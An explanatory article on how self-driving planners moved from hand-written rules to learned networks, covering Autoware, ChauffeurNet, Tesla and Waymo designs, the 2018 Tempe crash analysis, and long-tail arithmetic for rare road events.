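# Machine learning in place of hand-written driving rules, and why learned driving is hard to debug

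## How driving software is written and how it is trained

Driving software takes readings from an automated car's cameras and other sensors and sends commands to the steering, motor and brakes. For most of the field's history, engineers wrote the decision-making part by hand. They thought of a situation, decided what the car should do in it, and wrote code for that. Companies have since moved much of this work to neural networks, which learn driving behaviour from recordings of human drivers, often from large fleets of customer or company cars. The companies hope that enough recordings will cover the rare situations that no engineer thought to list. But the driving logic then consists of a very large set of numbers, which nobody can read the way they would read code.

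The benefits of replacing hand-written driving rules with machine learning, and the difficulty of debugging the result, depend on which part of the software a company has replaced and how it trained the replacement.

### One parked car, two planners

Suppose a car is driving down a two-way street where a vehicle is parked half in its lane and another car is approaching from the opposite direction. Classical driving software handles this in a sequence of steps, which *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (Nebot and Berrio Perez, 2026) describes. Perception turns the sensor readings into objects, here a stationary vehicle 60 metres ahead and a moving one beyond it. Prediction estimates where the moving vehicle will be over the next several seconds. Planning chooses a path and a speed, and control converts these into steering angle, throttle and brake. Most of the argument about learned driving concerns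 the part that does the planning, called the planner.

Autoware, an open-source driving system, has a hand-written planner for almost exactly this scene. Its documentation, *Avoidance module for static objects*, lists the tests that the software applies to a stopped vehicle. The module checks how long the vehicle has stood still and whether it is close to a traffic light or a crosswalk, where it may only be queueing. To tell whether the vehicle is parked, the module divides the vehicle's distance from the lane's centre by the distance it could have moved over, and compares the result with a threshold. The module leaves at least 0.7 metres of clearance for a parked car, because a door may open, and at least 0.2 metres for other stopped cars. Where there is room, it adds up to 0.3 metres more.

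The sideways shift is the sum of how far the obstacle reaches past the lane's centre, the clearance, and half the car's width. If the parked car reaches exactly to the centre of a lane 3.5 metres wide and the clearance is 0.7 metres, a car 1.8 metres wide has to move over by 0 + 0.7 + 0.9 = 1.6 metres, which puts its far side 0.75 metres into the oncoming lane. The distance it needs for the move is 4 × (*l* / 2*j*)^(1/3) × *v*, where *l* is the shift, *v* the speed and *j* the permitted sideways jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes). At 10 metres per second and a jerk of 1 metre per second cubed, the distance is about 37 metres. One setting determines whether the module may use the oncoming lane. If its safety check finds that an approaching car makes the path unsafe, the module cancels the manoeuvre and sets a stopping point behind the parked car until the way is clear.

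Each of these numbers is a named setting in a file. In an example from Autoware's tuning guide, an engineer setting up a small vehicle bars it from the oncoming lane and cuts the extra clearance from 0.5 to 0.3 metres. The guide warns that the car may then find no way around some obstacles, so the engineer can state the effect of the edit before making it. The documentation also makes the weakness clear, since it restricts the module to simple situations with stationary objects and tells developers to check its output again at a later stage.

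*ChauffeurNet* (Bansal, Krizhevsky and Ogale, 2018), a paper from Waymo, the company that grew out of Google's self-driving project, replaced the planner with a neural network and kept the rest of the chain. The perception software drew the scene as a set of pictures seen from above, showing the road, the traffic lights, the intended route and a box for every other road user. From these pictures the network produced the car's future positions one at a time, forming a path for the controller to follow. The network contained no test for "parked" and no figure of 0.7 metres, but it also failed in this scene. After copying 30 million examples of human driving, about 60 days' worth, it would get stuck behind a car parked on a narrow street or run into it, although there was a way past.

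### What training changes

A neural network is a long series of simple calculations. It takes in numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel, multiplies them by stored numbers called weights, adds up the results and applies a simple function. It repeats this layer after layer until it produces a few numbers, which here describe a path. Engineers choose the number of layers and how they connect, and training sets the weights.

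Imitation learning trains a network on recordings of human driving. *End-to-end Autonomous Driving* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2023), a survey of more than 270 papers, defines the aim of its most common form as minimising the average of ℓ(π_θ(*s*), *a*). Here *s* is a recorded situation, *a* is what the human driver did in it, π_θ(*s*) is what the network would do with its present weights θ, and ℓ, the loss, measures the gap between the two. Suppose the driver moved over by 1.6 metres and the network's output is 0.4 metres. Back-propagation works through the layers from output to input and calculates whether a small increase in each weight would widen or narrow the gap. The training program then moves each weight a little in the direction that narrows it and goes on to the next example. This procedure does not record why the driver moved over. Once the car is on the road, its weights normally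 stay fixed until the company sends out a new version.

A network that learns by copying competent drivers gets few examples of how to recover from a mistake. Bansal and colleagues created some artificially. They displaced the car in recorded examples by up to half a metre and computed a smooth path back. They also added losses that penalised collisions and leaving the road. With these changes, the network drove a real car.

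Reinforcement learning replaces the recorded driver with a score, called the reward. The network tries actions, and training makes those that lead to higher scores more likely. For the parked car, it might attempt the pass thousands of times, gaining points for progress and losing them for a collision or hard braking. Because the network has to make mistakes to learn, nearly all of this happens in simulation. In principle, it can learn to drive better than the humans in the recordings. But an engineer still has to write the reward, so the engineer's judgement goes into the scoring formula used in training instead of the code in the car. Chen and colleagues warn that simple rewards, such as progress plus collision avoidance, may encourage risky behaviour.

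When Chen and colleagues wrote their survey, they knew of no end-to-end driving result in which reinforcement learning alone could compete with imitation. Companies now tend to combine the two. According to Nebot and Berrio Perez, they usually train the system by imitation until it drives like a competent human in ordinary traffic, then use reinforcement learning for rare and dangerous situations.

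### Open-loop and closed-loop tests

Engineers can test a planner without putting it on a road in two ways. One is an open-loop test, in which they feed it recorded sensor data, compare its plan with what the human driver did next, and move on to the next recorded moment regardless of the plan. This is cheap and uses recordings of real traffic. But Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) likens it to stepping into a video replay, because an oncoming car keeps its recorded speed even if the software pulls out in front of it.

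Open-loop scores can mislead in both directions. If the recorded driver waited behind the parked car and the software would have gone first, the test counts an error, even if both choices were sound. A plan that runs ten centimetres too close to the parked car scores well, because the test returns the car to the human's position at the next recorded moment. On a real street, the next plan starts from the wrong position, one that is rarer in the recordings, so the next error is likely to be larger. Bansal and colleagues call this build-up of errors the key challenge. Ashok Elluswamy, who leads AI development at Tesla, made the same concession about his company's methods at a research workshop in Elluswamy (2025), *A Peek into Tesla’s Autonomous Future*. He said that a system trained simply on more and more driver data can look excellent in open loop and still drive poorly.

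In a closed-loop test, the software drives a simulated car, other road users respond, and the software must handle the consequences. In February, Waymo (2026) presented a simulator called the Waymo World Model, which generates artificial camera and lidar data (lidar measures distance with laser light). The company says its software drives billions of miles in such virtual worlds. Tesla has a network that takes past camera images and an action and generates the images that would follow. Its engineers use it to rerun old failures with newer software, such as a case where a car passed too close to a pedestrian. However, closed-loop results depend on the simulator's accuracy, and Chen and colleagues caution that they may not carry over to real roads.

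### Four designs

There are at least four kinds of self-driving car, which differ in what engineers write and in what one part of the software passes to the next. Public discussion tends to cover only two, one that runs on rules and one that runs on AI.

| Design | What engineers write | What training sets | What passes between the parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned perception with a hand-written planner | The tests, margins and costs that select a path | The recognition of objects, lanes and lights | Readable objects, positions and speeds |
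| A learned planner among separate modules | The boundaries between modules, and the controller | Perception and planner, each for its own task | Readable objects, positions and speeds |
| Modules trained jointly | The division into modules and the choice of readable outputs | All modules together, for the final plan | Learned codes, usually with readable objects beside them |
| One network from camera to motion | The network's structure, the choice of data, the reward | Everything from pixels to the next action | Nothing that a person must be able to read |

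Joint training matters because modules with separate goals can each do well while the car drives badly. Chen and colleagues point out that engineers train a detector for its average accuracy over all objects, whereas a planner has to be safe and comfortable. Placing a parked car's wing mirror 20 centimetres too far to the right barely lowers the detector's score, but the error matters a great deal when the car is about to squeeze past. In joint training, back-propagation uses the error in the planned path to adjust the weights of the perception module, so perception improves where the driving depends on it.

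"End-to-end" properly covers both jointly trained modules and the single network. Chen and colleagues say that such a system need not be a black box and may have readable intermediate outputs. Dragomir Anguelov of Waymo, quoted in Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think*, likewise says that the phrase describes a way of training and does not specify an architecture. Many people nevertheless use it only for the single network, so a company can criticize "pure end-to-end" systems while training its own end to end.

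### How Tesla and Waymo changed their software

The single network is the older idea. In 1988 ALVINN, a small neural network, steered a vehicle using images from a camera and a laser range finder, and the chip maker NVIDIA revived the approach in 2016 with a network that steered from camera images. According to Nebot and Berrio Perez, these early systems managed only fairly simple highway driving. Companies kept using separate modules for city traffic. Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) reports that Waymo in its early days ran many specialised models, including one to detect pedestrians and another to tell when a light turned green.

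Tesla made the most public switch from hand-written rules to learned driving. In August 2023 its chief executive, Elon Musk, broadcast a drive with version 12 of the company's Full Self-Driving (FSD) software. *Key Takeaways From Tesla CEO Elon Musk's FSD V12 Test Drive* (Kothari, 2023) reports his claim that version 11 contained over 300,000 lines of C++ code for explicit control and that version 12 had "basically none of that". Version 12 had no line of code defining a roundabout. Tesla now had to change the car's behaviour through training. Musk said the company had artificially trained the system to obey stop signs because regulators insisted. During the broadcast, the car still rolled over the line at one stop sign.

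Tesla's release note, reproduced in Electrek's *Tesla finally releases FSD v12, its last hope for self-driving*, makes a narrower claim than Musk's speech. It says that a single network replaced over 300,000 lines of code in the "city-streets driving stack". Highway driving followed, and Fortune (2025) dates the complete switch to the end of September 2024. Nebot and Berrio Perez write that version 12 replaced the entire driving stack, which overstates what its first release did. The line count is Tesla's own figure, and neither Musk nor the release note listed the hand-written code that remained elsewhere in the car.

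Tesla's reasons for using a learned system had more to do with judgement than recognition. Elluswamy said that separate modules had been much easier to debug, but that his team could not put human preferences into code. His example is a large puddle on a two-way road. A driver who can see that nobody is coming steers around it through the oncoming lane. A planner that scores its options explicitly needs a number for how unpleasant the puddle is relative to the risk of using that lane. *Building Foundational Models for Robotics at Tesla* (Elluswamy, 2026) describes the present system as one large network that takes in camera video, maps, the route, the car's own motion and sound. In his illustration, about two billion units of data go in for 30 seconds of driving and two come out, the next steering and the next acceleration. The same network can also output the vehicles, lights and road edges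 it detects, which engineers use for debugging.

Waymo now trains its modules jointly. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) divides its model into three parts. A sensor fusion encoder quickly combines camera, lidar and radar data and produces both readable objects and learned codes. A vision-language model, which Waymo trained using Google's Gemini, works more slowly and handles unusual scenes. If a vehicle ahead is on fire, for example, it can signal that the car should take another route, even if the lane beside the fire is free. A world decoder uses the output of both to predict what other road users will do and generate the car's path. A slide in Tsui's *ML at Waymo* (2026) shows the same three parts. During training, the error signal passes back through the whole model. Waymo then uses large versions of the model to train smaller ones that are fast enough for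 the car, and a separate layer checks each path before the car follows it.

The familiar contrast between Tesla's AI and Waymo's rules is therefore wrong, or at least years out of date. Understanding AI suggests that both sides may exaggerate their remaining differences, because Waymo's design without its fusion encoder would be close to Tesla's, and a diagram from Wayve, a British company that also advertises a single network, includes a "safety expert sub-system". But Srikanth Thirumalai, who runs Waymo's onboard software, told Axios in August 2026 that pure end-to-end systems do not meet the company's safety bar at its scale. Axios noted that the standards Waymo recommends also favour the company with the longest record. Neither Waymo nor Tesla has published a comparison of the two designs on the same roads.

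### Supervised and driverless

The consequences of a fault in any of these systems depend on whether someone is there to catch it. In supervised driver assistance, which the industry calls Level 2, the software may steer, brake and change lanes for a whole trip, but a human driver has to watch throughout and take over at once when it errs. At Level 4, the car drives with nobody on watch behind the wheel, but only within a stated operational design domain, meaning the roads, weather, speeds and other conditions in which it is permitted to drive itself. Waymo opened its service in Austin, Texas, inside a fixed boundary and widened that boundary as results came in. If the parked car is on a street outside the domain, a Level 4 system should not be driving there, whereas a supervised system may be and would rely on its driver.

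Tesla sells supervised self-driving software and also runs a driverless taxi service. In June 2026 Elluswamy said 1.3 million vehicles had the company's self-driving software. Engadget's *Tesla plans to start selling Cybercabs by the end of the year* (2026) reports that owners can get only the supervised version. Tesla expects to switch on the driverless version in some customer cars around the second quarter of 2027. Its Cybercab, a two-seater without a steering wheel or pedals, began carrying passengers in parts of Austin in September 2026 and, according to Teslarati's *Tesla Cybercab without steering wheel and pedals expands public rides to Dallas* (2026), in Dallas on 19 November. Waymo has passed 200 million driverless miles. UA.News' *Tesla to roll out Cybercab in Dallas next month*, citing TechCrunch's figures, reports that Waymo has more than 4,000 robotaxis in over a dozen cities,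 while Tesla has small fleets in Texas and Florida. It also reports that Elluswamy acknowledged that both the software's abilities and regulation are holding back a wider launch.

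## Why driving conditions cannot all be listed in advance

When engineers confine a driverless car to certain streets and weather, they assume its software can handle whatever happens there. Hand-written driving software contains many such assumptions, which take several forms and fail in different ways.

### Forms of hand-written anticipation

The simplest hand-written driving rule is an if-then rule, such as Autoware's instruction to leave at least 0.7 metres beside a parked car because a door may open. This rule works as long as a door is the widest thing likely to come out of a parked vehicle, but it fails when a driver is pulling a ladder sideways out of a van.

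A planner that uses penalty points chooses what to do while the car is on the road. It generates many possible paths, adds up the points for each and takes the path with the fewest. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each second of delay adds 1 point and a collision adds 10 million. Waiting 20 seconds behind a delivery van adds 20 points. Passing it, with a delay of 2 seconds and a one-in-a-million chance of a collision, adds 12, so the car passes. If an engineer doubles the collision penalty, passing adds 22 points and the car waits. With either penalty, the engineer assumes that the same trade-off between safety and time suits every street, both at school closing time and at midnight.

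Engineers also write rules to predict what other road users will do. One way is to assign a goal to each type of object, so the software assumes that a vehicle in a lane will continue along it and a pedestrian at a crosswalk will cross. This works if the software identifies the type correctly and the road user has the goal assigned to that type.

A limit on where the car may drive rules out conditions that the engineers did not prepare for. The limit helps only if someone or something notices when the car has left the permitted conditions. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) lists enforcing such limits among the jobs that the human driver used to do.

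All four depend on an earlier choice of what the software can represent. According to Understanding AI, a programmer decided what early self-driving systems would record about each object. For a vehicle, that might be its type, its speed and whether a turn signal was on. No rule, cost or forecast could then use any other information. Dmitri Dolgov, Waymo's co-chief executive, told the newsletter that driving is not a task for which one can "just enumerate a set of variables".

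### The crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car from Uber's self-driving division struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was driving itself at about 45 miles per hour while an employee supervised from the driver's seat. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the software's decisions from the car's data in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

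The car's radar detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact, when she was about 107 metres away. The software then tried to classify her, because its forecast of her path depended on the classification.

| Seconds before impact | What the software took her for | Where it expected her to go |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | No forecast |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Nowhere |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Nowhere |
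| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and unknown object by turns | Nowhere and along the left lane by turns |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Nowhere |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Nowhere, but partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Into the car's path |

Whenever an object's label changed, the software discarded its earlier positions. Without them it could not tell that the object was moving, so it usually predicted that the object would stay where it was. If a label lasted long enough for a new track to build up, the software applied the goal for that label, which for a vehicle or bicycle in a lane was to travel along the lane. Neither forecast crossed the car's path, but the woman was walking across the road. At 1.5 seconds the software planned to steer around her to the right, but 0.3 seconds later there was no longer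 room.

Even with the correct label, the software might not have predicted that the person would cross, because Uber's engineers had given pedestrians a goal of crossing only near a crosswalk. It could still predict a crossing elsewhere from a pedestrian's measured movement, but only if it kept recognising the person as a pedestrian.

In Tempe, the braking rules then used up 1.0 of the last 1.2 seconds. The engineers had defined an emergency as a situation that called for braking harder than 7 metres per second squared, or for braking that built up faster than 5 metres per second cubed. In an emergency, the software suppressed braking for one second while it checked the hazard and looked for another path, or the operator took over. It did not alert the operator when the delay began. Uber told the investigators that it had added the delay because false alarms might otherwise cause unnecessary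 extreme manoeuvres. After the delay, the software would brake if permitted braking could still prevent the collision. Otherwise, it would sound an alert and slow the car gradually, because the engineers had not provided for hard braking just to soften an impact. Even without the delay, the limits would have allowed little braking, because at 5 metres per second cubed it takes 1.4 seconds to reach 7 metres per second squared.

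Investigators could find the engineers' wrong assumptions. They traced the wrong forecasts and the late reaction to particular design decisions, which Uber then changed. The revised software kept an object's past positions when its label changed, allowed for pedestrians crossing anywhere, and braked in an emergency without the delay. Uber simulated the crash with the new version and reported that the software recognised the pedestrian 88 metres away, began braking more than four seconds before the original moment of impact, and avoided the collision. The simulation replayed only this crash. Because people could read the rules, investigators could trace the consequences of the perception error, but the NTSB account of the software's design does not give a cause for the changes of label.

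The Tempe crash involved a common situation, so it also doesn't show that driving conditions are too varied to list. Uber's cars had driven that route about 50,000 times, and their operators routinely met people crossing away from crosswalks. Uber trained its operators for such encounters on a closed course but made no provision for them in its planner, so a better list would have helped. The NTSB named the operator's distraction by her phone as the probable cause and the company's poor safety procedures as a contributing one. Tech Brew (2026) observes that many recent robotaxi mishaps, such as Waymo's trouble with school buses, also involve situations too common to count as edge cases, the industry's term for rare or unusual situations. Showing that conditions cannot all be listed requires evidence that even careful engineers would fail to list them.

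### Exceptions, and a rule that needs fewer of them

Twenty features of a scene that can each be present or absent, such as rain, darkness, a cyclist or a blocked lane, can combine in just over a million ways. Most combinations need no special treatment, but an engineer cannot tell which ones do without considering them. The forum post *What's Hard About Long Tails?* makes the point geometrically, arguing that a space with many dimensions has exponentially many corners and that patching one does nothing for the others.

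The features can be ordinary. In *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, Philip Koopman, an engineer who has worked on self-driving safety for about 30 years, gives the example of a person with a hand on the pole of a stop sign. If the pole is fixed in the ground, the car should stop, let the person cross if they want to, and then go. If a construction worker is holding the pole, the car should wait until the worker turns the sign to "slow". A recording of each object on its own would not show the difference.

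Koopman's other examples show how a short rule gains exceptions. A car should stop at a stop sign and then proceed when the way is clear. A school crossing guard's sign is an exception, because the car must wait as long as the guard holds it out. But if the guard lets the sign hang at their side, the car should ignore it. A stop sign on a school bus counts only when it is extended. Rules can also conflict. If a student at a corner is wearing a T-shirt with a stop sign printed on it, the software has to decide whether the rule for signs or the rule for pedestrians comes first. Engineers add each exception because the previous version gives the wrong answer in some situation, and they cannot know which exception will be the last.

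Some exceptions would override nearly everything else. In *Expecting the Unexpected*, Marron, Pollack and colleagues (2020) reproduce a 2011 television image of drivers in Japan making U-turns to escape a tsunami. They accept that automated systems will meet situations nobody considered at design time, but argue that a system can still handle them correctly the first time.

Even hand-written software can handle many situations with rules about a few physical quantities, so an engineer does not have to name everything that could be in the road. One such quantity is the time to collision, which is the distance to an object divided by the speed at which the car is closing on it. A car travelling at 20 metres per second towards a stationary object 60 metres away has 3 seconds. A rule that makes the car brake whenever a solid object will be in its path within 3 seconds covers a horse, a fallen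 sofa and many other objects that no engineer listed.

The Tempe evidence partly supports this reply. Volvo had fitted the car with automatic emergency braking, which Uber switched off during self-driving, partly because the two systems' radars could interfere. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movement. Its system avoided the collision in 17 and reduced the impact speed to less than 10 miles per hour in the other three. However, the simulation assumed perfect sensors, and Volvo's system also recognised pedestrians, cyclists and large animals, so it did not rely on free space alone.

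The rule also depends on assumptions, such as how hard the car can brake. At 20 metres per second, a car that can brake at 7 metres per second squared stops in about 29 metres. On a patch of oil where it can manage only 3, it needs 67 metres and hits an object 60 metres away. False alarms, which were Uber's reason for the one-second delay, remain a problem for any rule that brakes for every apparent obstacle. And a rule about free space does not cover the worker's stop sign. Koopman once saw a person at the roadside and a dog in the middle of the road, with clear space between them. He slowed because something about the scene felt risky, then looked more closely and realised that the dog was on its hind legs, straining against a cable leash he could not see. Driving through the gap would have snagged the leash.

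A few general rules can therefore cover many collisions with visible objects, but not every situation that calls for judgement. How much driving the rules fail to cover depends on how many rare situations exist and how often a car meets one.

### The long tail, defined and worked through

People in the industry call this problem the long tail. Liu and Feng (2022), in *“Curse of rarity” for autonomous vehicles*, complained that nobody had properly defined or analysed it. The phrase also tends to blur rare events with unforeseen ones. *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (2021) illustrates the difference with the stock market crash of 1987, a very rare event that a few people had foreseen. Similarly, an engineer may know that aircraft sometimes land on motorways but have no recording of one doing so.

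The long tail can be defined exactly by sorting everything a car can meet into kinds. Let λ_i be the average number of times per mile that a car meets kind *i*, and let *n* be the number of miles the whole fleet has driven. If encounters are independent, the chance that the fleet has never met kind *i* is e^(−λ_i *n*). The rate at which a car meets kinds new to the fleet is then the sum of λ_i × e^(−λ_i *n*) over all kinds. The tail is long for that fleet if this sum is still a large part of the total rate, which is the sum of all the λ_i. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* describes the same pattern as a large number of hazards that each arrive very infrequently.

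Suppose there are one million kinds of rare event, and a car meets each kind once per 100 billion miles on average. The car would then meet one kind or another about every 100,000 miles, even though each kind alone seems too rare to be worth preparing for.

After the fleet has driven 30 billion miles, the chance that it has missed a given kind is e^(−0.3), or about 74%. Its 300,000 encounters have covered about 259,000 kinds, leaving 741,000 unseen. Even if engineers repair the software perfectly for every kind the fleet has met, a car will still encounter an unseen kind about every 135,000 miles. Those 259,000 repairs would lengthen the interval by about a third. Doubling the fleet's distance to 60 billion miles would lengthen it only to about 182,000 miles. Reaching a million miles between unseen kinds would take about 230 billion miles of driving.

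A short tail behaves differently. Suppose there are only 100 kinds of rare event, and a car meets each kind once every 10 million miles. Early on, this car meets a rare event every 100,000 miles, the same as the other car.

| | Short tail | Long tail |
|---|---|---|
| Number of kinds | 100 | 1,000,000 |
| Miles between encounters with a given kind | 10 million | 100 billion |
| Miles between encounters with any kind | 100,000 | 100,000 |
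| Share of kinds unseen after 100 million fleet miles | 0.005% | 99.9% |
| Share of kinds unseen after 30 billion fleet miles | Practically none | 74% |

With the short tail, 100 million miles are enough to meet each kind of rare event about ten times, and a company can cover them all by driving more. So to find out whether its tail is short or long, a company needs to know how often each kind repeats, not just the overall rate of rare events.

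### Estimating the share that nobody has seen

Statisticians can measure this without knowing how many kinds exist. *Optimal estimation of high-order missing masses, and the rare-type match problem* (2023) traces the method to the work of Alan Turing and Irving J. Good at Bletchley Park, the British codebreaking centre, in the 1940s. Biologists use the same idea to estimate how many more genomes they must sequence to find the genetic variants they have missed.

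*How Much is Unseen Depends Chiefly on Information About the Seen* (2024) illustrates the problem with an urn of coloured balls. Someone draws a ball, notes its colour, puts it back and repeats. The simplest estimate of a colour's probability is the share of draws in which it appeared. These shares add up to 100%, which leaves no probability for colours not yet drawn. The Good-Turing estimate, given as a formula in *Rarity of Singletons Matters & Supplementary Materials* (2026), puts the chance that the next draw is a new colour at Φ₁/*n*, where Φ₁ is the number of colours drawn exactly once and *n* is now the number of draws.

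This works because a draw's colour is missing from the rest of the record exactly when that colour came up only once. The share of draws with such a colour is therefore the share that would have been new to someone who had seen all the others. The next draw also follows a record of draws already seen, so its chance of showing a new colour is about the same.

In the invented fleet, about 222,000 kinds have turned up exactly once in 300,000 encounters. Dividing 222,000 by 300,000 gives 74%, which matches the direct calculation, and the company could have worked it out from its own records. A related formula, the Good-Toulmin estimate, predicts how many new kinds will turn up in further encounters. For another 300,000 encounters, the estimate is the number of kinds seen once, minus the number seen twice, plus the number seen three times, and so on. Here that is 222,000 − 33,000 + 3,000, or about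 192,000 new kinds in the next 30 billion miles.

If encounters are independent, the Good-Turing estimate is precise at this scale. *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017) puts its worst-case average squared error at no more than 0.6179 divided by the number of draws, so the typical error for 300,000 encounters is at most about 0.14 percentage points. An error of that size is negligible beside 74%, but it is 14 times a true value of 0.01%, and very small values matter to a company that is nearly ready to remove the driver. *On consistent estimation of the missing mass* (2018) reports that the error as a proportion of the true value may never approach zero, however large the sample, unless the tail has a sufficiently regular shape.

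Road data also violate the assumption that encounters are independent. One flood can give a fleet a thousand similar encounters in an afternoon, which makes floods look familiar but reveals little about other conditions. Counting encounters also gives a harmless oddity the same weight as a deadly one. Most importantly, somebody has to decide which encounters are of the same kind.

### Koopman's heavy-tail argument

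Koopman has used this kind of arithmetic since at least 2018 to argue that companies cannot make cars safe just by collecting failures. In slides for a NASA workshop, Koopman (2018) compared two cars that each meet an unsafe surprise once per million miles. The first car has 100 possible surprises, so after a billion miles of testing its engineers have seen each one about ten times and, with luck, fixed them all. The second has 100,000, each occurring about once per hundred billion miles. The same testing uncovers 1% of them, and fixing those extends the interval between surprises from 1 million miles to 1.01 million. *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018) concludes that simply driving, failing and fixing may never make the second kind of car acceptably safe, and that it would have to cope with novelty and detect when it faced a surprise.

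In a more recent essay, Koopman says he thinks that companies have found "too many edge cases to catch them all", and that catching enough of them to make the rest tolerable will take at least a decade, if it is possible. Meanwhile, companies rely on remote assistants, people who advise a car from a distance when it needs help. This only works if the car can detect that it needs help, and Koopman warns that machine learning tends to be overconfident in situations it was not trained for. Mobileye's *why learning from data gets harder in the tail* likewise describes difficult driving scenarios as heavy-tailed, though Mobileye develops driving systems and has a commercial interest in how people see the problem.

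A list of driving conditions can be finite and still be too long to write in advance. *What's Hard About Long Tails?* includes a version of the objection that every tail ends somewhere, in which an insurer's losses cannot exceed the value of all the buildings it covers. But even with a finite million kinds of driving conditions, most were still unseen after 30 billion miles. New vehicles, road layouts and local habits also keep adding to the list.

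Koopman's definition of an edge case is harder to defend. He counts anything under-represented in the training data, and adds that every mistake an automated car makes, equipment defects aside, is an edge case by definition. A school bus is therefore an edge case if the car handles it badly, and no error could count against the theory. Evidence could, however, refute the separate claim that rare events on the road are too numerous to collect. Koopman's 2018 slide put a question mark after "Heavy Tail Distribution". A company with good records could test the claim by counting how many of its rare events have occurred only once.

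The result would still depend on how much learning to handle one kind of event helps with others. The arithmetic so far assumes that it doesn't help at all. If the million hypothetical kinds of event fall into 10,000 families of 100, and software that handles one member of a family handles them all, the fleet meets each family once per billion miles, or about 30 times in the same 30 billion miles. The chance that it has missed a given family is roughly one in ten trillion, so it has almost certainly met all 10,000.

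Engineers create one such family by hand when they write the rule about free space, because the same rule covers the horse and the sofa. Companies that train planners on fleet data hope that a network will learn many more families than engineers could write down. Koopman's two stop signs show how this can go wrong, since they look almost alike but require different behaviour. The long tail is therefore a strong argument against writing one response per situation. It is a strong argument against learned driving only if there is strong evidence that networks fail to apply what they learn from one rare situation to another.

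## How fleet data is turned into driving behaviour

The best argument that fleet data can teach a network whole families of rare situations has five premises:

1. The fleet is large enough to meet the rare situation.
2. The company's software recognises the recording as useful and keeps it.
3. The recording shows what the car should have done.
4. Training on the recording also improves the car's driving in similar situations that the fleet never recorded.
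5. The company can check the result before it releases the software.

If all five hold, the car can handle a situation for which nobody wrote a rule. If each held for 90% of rare situations, independently of the others, one round of training would deal with about 59% of them (0.9⁵). But the company can repeat the process, so a later round may catch what an earlier one missed.

### Elluswamy's case for end-to-end training

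In his 2025 talk, *A Peek into Tesla's Autonomous Future*, and in an X post quoted by the blogger qwagrox, Ashok Elluswamy of Tesla gave his reasons for training one network from camera to motion. His first reason is that human values are very hard to write as code and easier to learn from data. Besides the puddle, he gives the example of braking for an obstacle. A car travelling at 20 metres per second can brake at 2 metres per second squared and stop in 100 metres, or it can wait, brake twice as hard and stop in 50. Both choices avoid the obstacle, but people find late braking uncomfortable and early braking slow, and the balance they prefer changes with the speed and the situation.

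Elluswamy also showed a Tesla waiting for the last of several chickens to cross the road, although there was no collision risk. Another Tesla reversed and drove around some geese that were standing still. Teslarati's *Tesla VP explains why end-to-end AI is the future of self-driving* quotes him as calling such choices "mini-trolley problems", after the philosophical puzzle about whether to divert a runaway tram towards fewer people. He argues that a car trained on human driving learns human values. It can also learn human habits, and Musk has said that Tesla had to train its cars artificially to obey stop signs.

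Another of Elluswamy's reasons is that the interface between perception, prediction and planning is ill-defined. Suppose the perception software assigns a 60% probability that an object ahead is a plastic bag and 40% that it is a rock. If it outputs only "plastic bag", the planner won't slow the car for a possible rock. Engineers can pass the uncertainty along too, but then every later module has to handle it, which Elluswamy says is really hard. With end-to-end training, engineers don't have to decide in advance what perception should output. This is a good reason for joint training, but it applies equally to Waymo's three-part model, so it doesn't favour a single network.

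He adds that a single network takes the same time to run in every scene, whereas code with many branches may take longer in a complicated one. He also thinks end-to-end training fits the "bitter lesson", the computer scientist Richard Sutton's thesis that general methods that use growing computing power eventually beat methods built on human knowledge. Finally, he says that end-to-end training scales easily to the long tail of rare events. This last claim depends on the five premises, but his other reasons could all be correct even if the car learned nothing about rare events from fleet data.

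In reply, qwagrox accepts the engineering advantages but argues that a driver who sees the puddle thinks about visibility and water, while a network may only associate dark, reflective patches with steering. Such a network might also swerve around a sheet of black plastic. The post doesn't include any test of whether a Tesla does this.

### How often a fleet meets a rare event

If cars meet an event once per billion miles on average, a fleet that drives *n* billion miles will meet it an average of *n* times. The chance that the fleet meets it at least once is 1 − e^(−*n*). A fleet that drives 30 billion miles would meet the event 30 times on average, and a fleet that drives 200 million miles would have an 18% chance of meeting it at least once.

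Waymo reports a total of 271.3 million driverless miles through June 2026. Basenor's *Tesla FSD Hits 13 Billion Miles as User Base Reaches 1.5 Million* (2026) reports that by early August Teslas had driven 13 billion miles with supervised self-driving switched on, including 5 billion in urban areas. Basenor sells Tesla accessories and took the figures from posts on X. Tesla's *Article 39*, a page on its own site presenting evidence for regulatory exemptions, gives nearly 2 billion miles for 2025 alone.

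| Distance driven | Expected encounters with a once-per-billion-mile event | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 200 million miles | 0.2 | 18% |
| 271.3 million miles (Waymo, driverless) | 0.27 | 24% |
| 5 billion miles (Tesla, supervised, urban) | 5 | 99.3% |
| 13 billion miles (Tesla, supervised, all roads) | 13 | Over 99.99% |
| 30 billion miles | 30 | Practically certain |

Tesla can collect data from more than its self-driving miles, because its cars can also record while their owners drive. Teslarati reports Elluswamy's figure of 500 years of driving every day, or about 4.4 million hours. At an assumed average of 30 miles per hour, that is about 130 million miles a day. At that rate, the fleet would meet a once-per-billion-mile event roughly every eight days and cover 30 billion miles in under eight months. Drive Tesla Canada's *Tesla Releases New FSD Safety Stats After Crossing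 8.2 Billion Miles Driven* (2026) reports that the cars covered more than 20 million miles a day with self-driving switched on in early 2026, which means one such event every 50 days or less.

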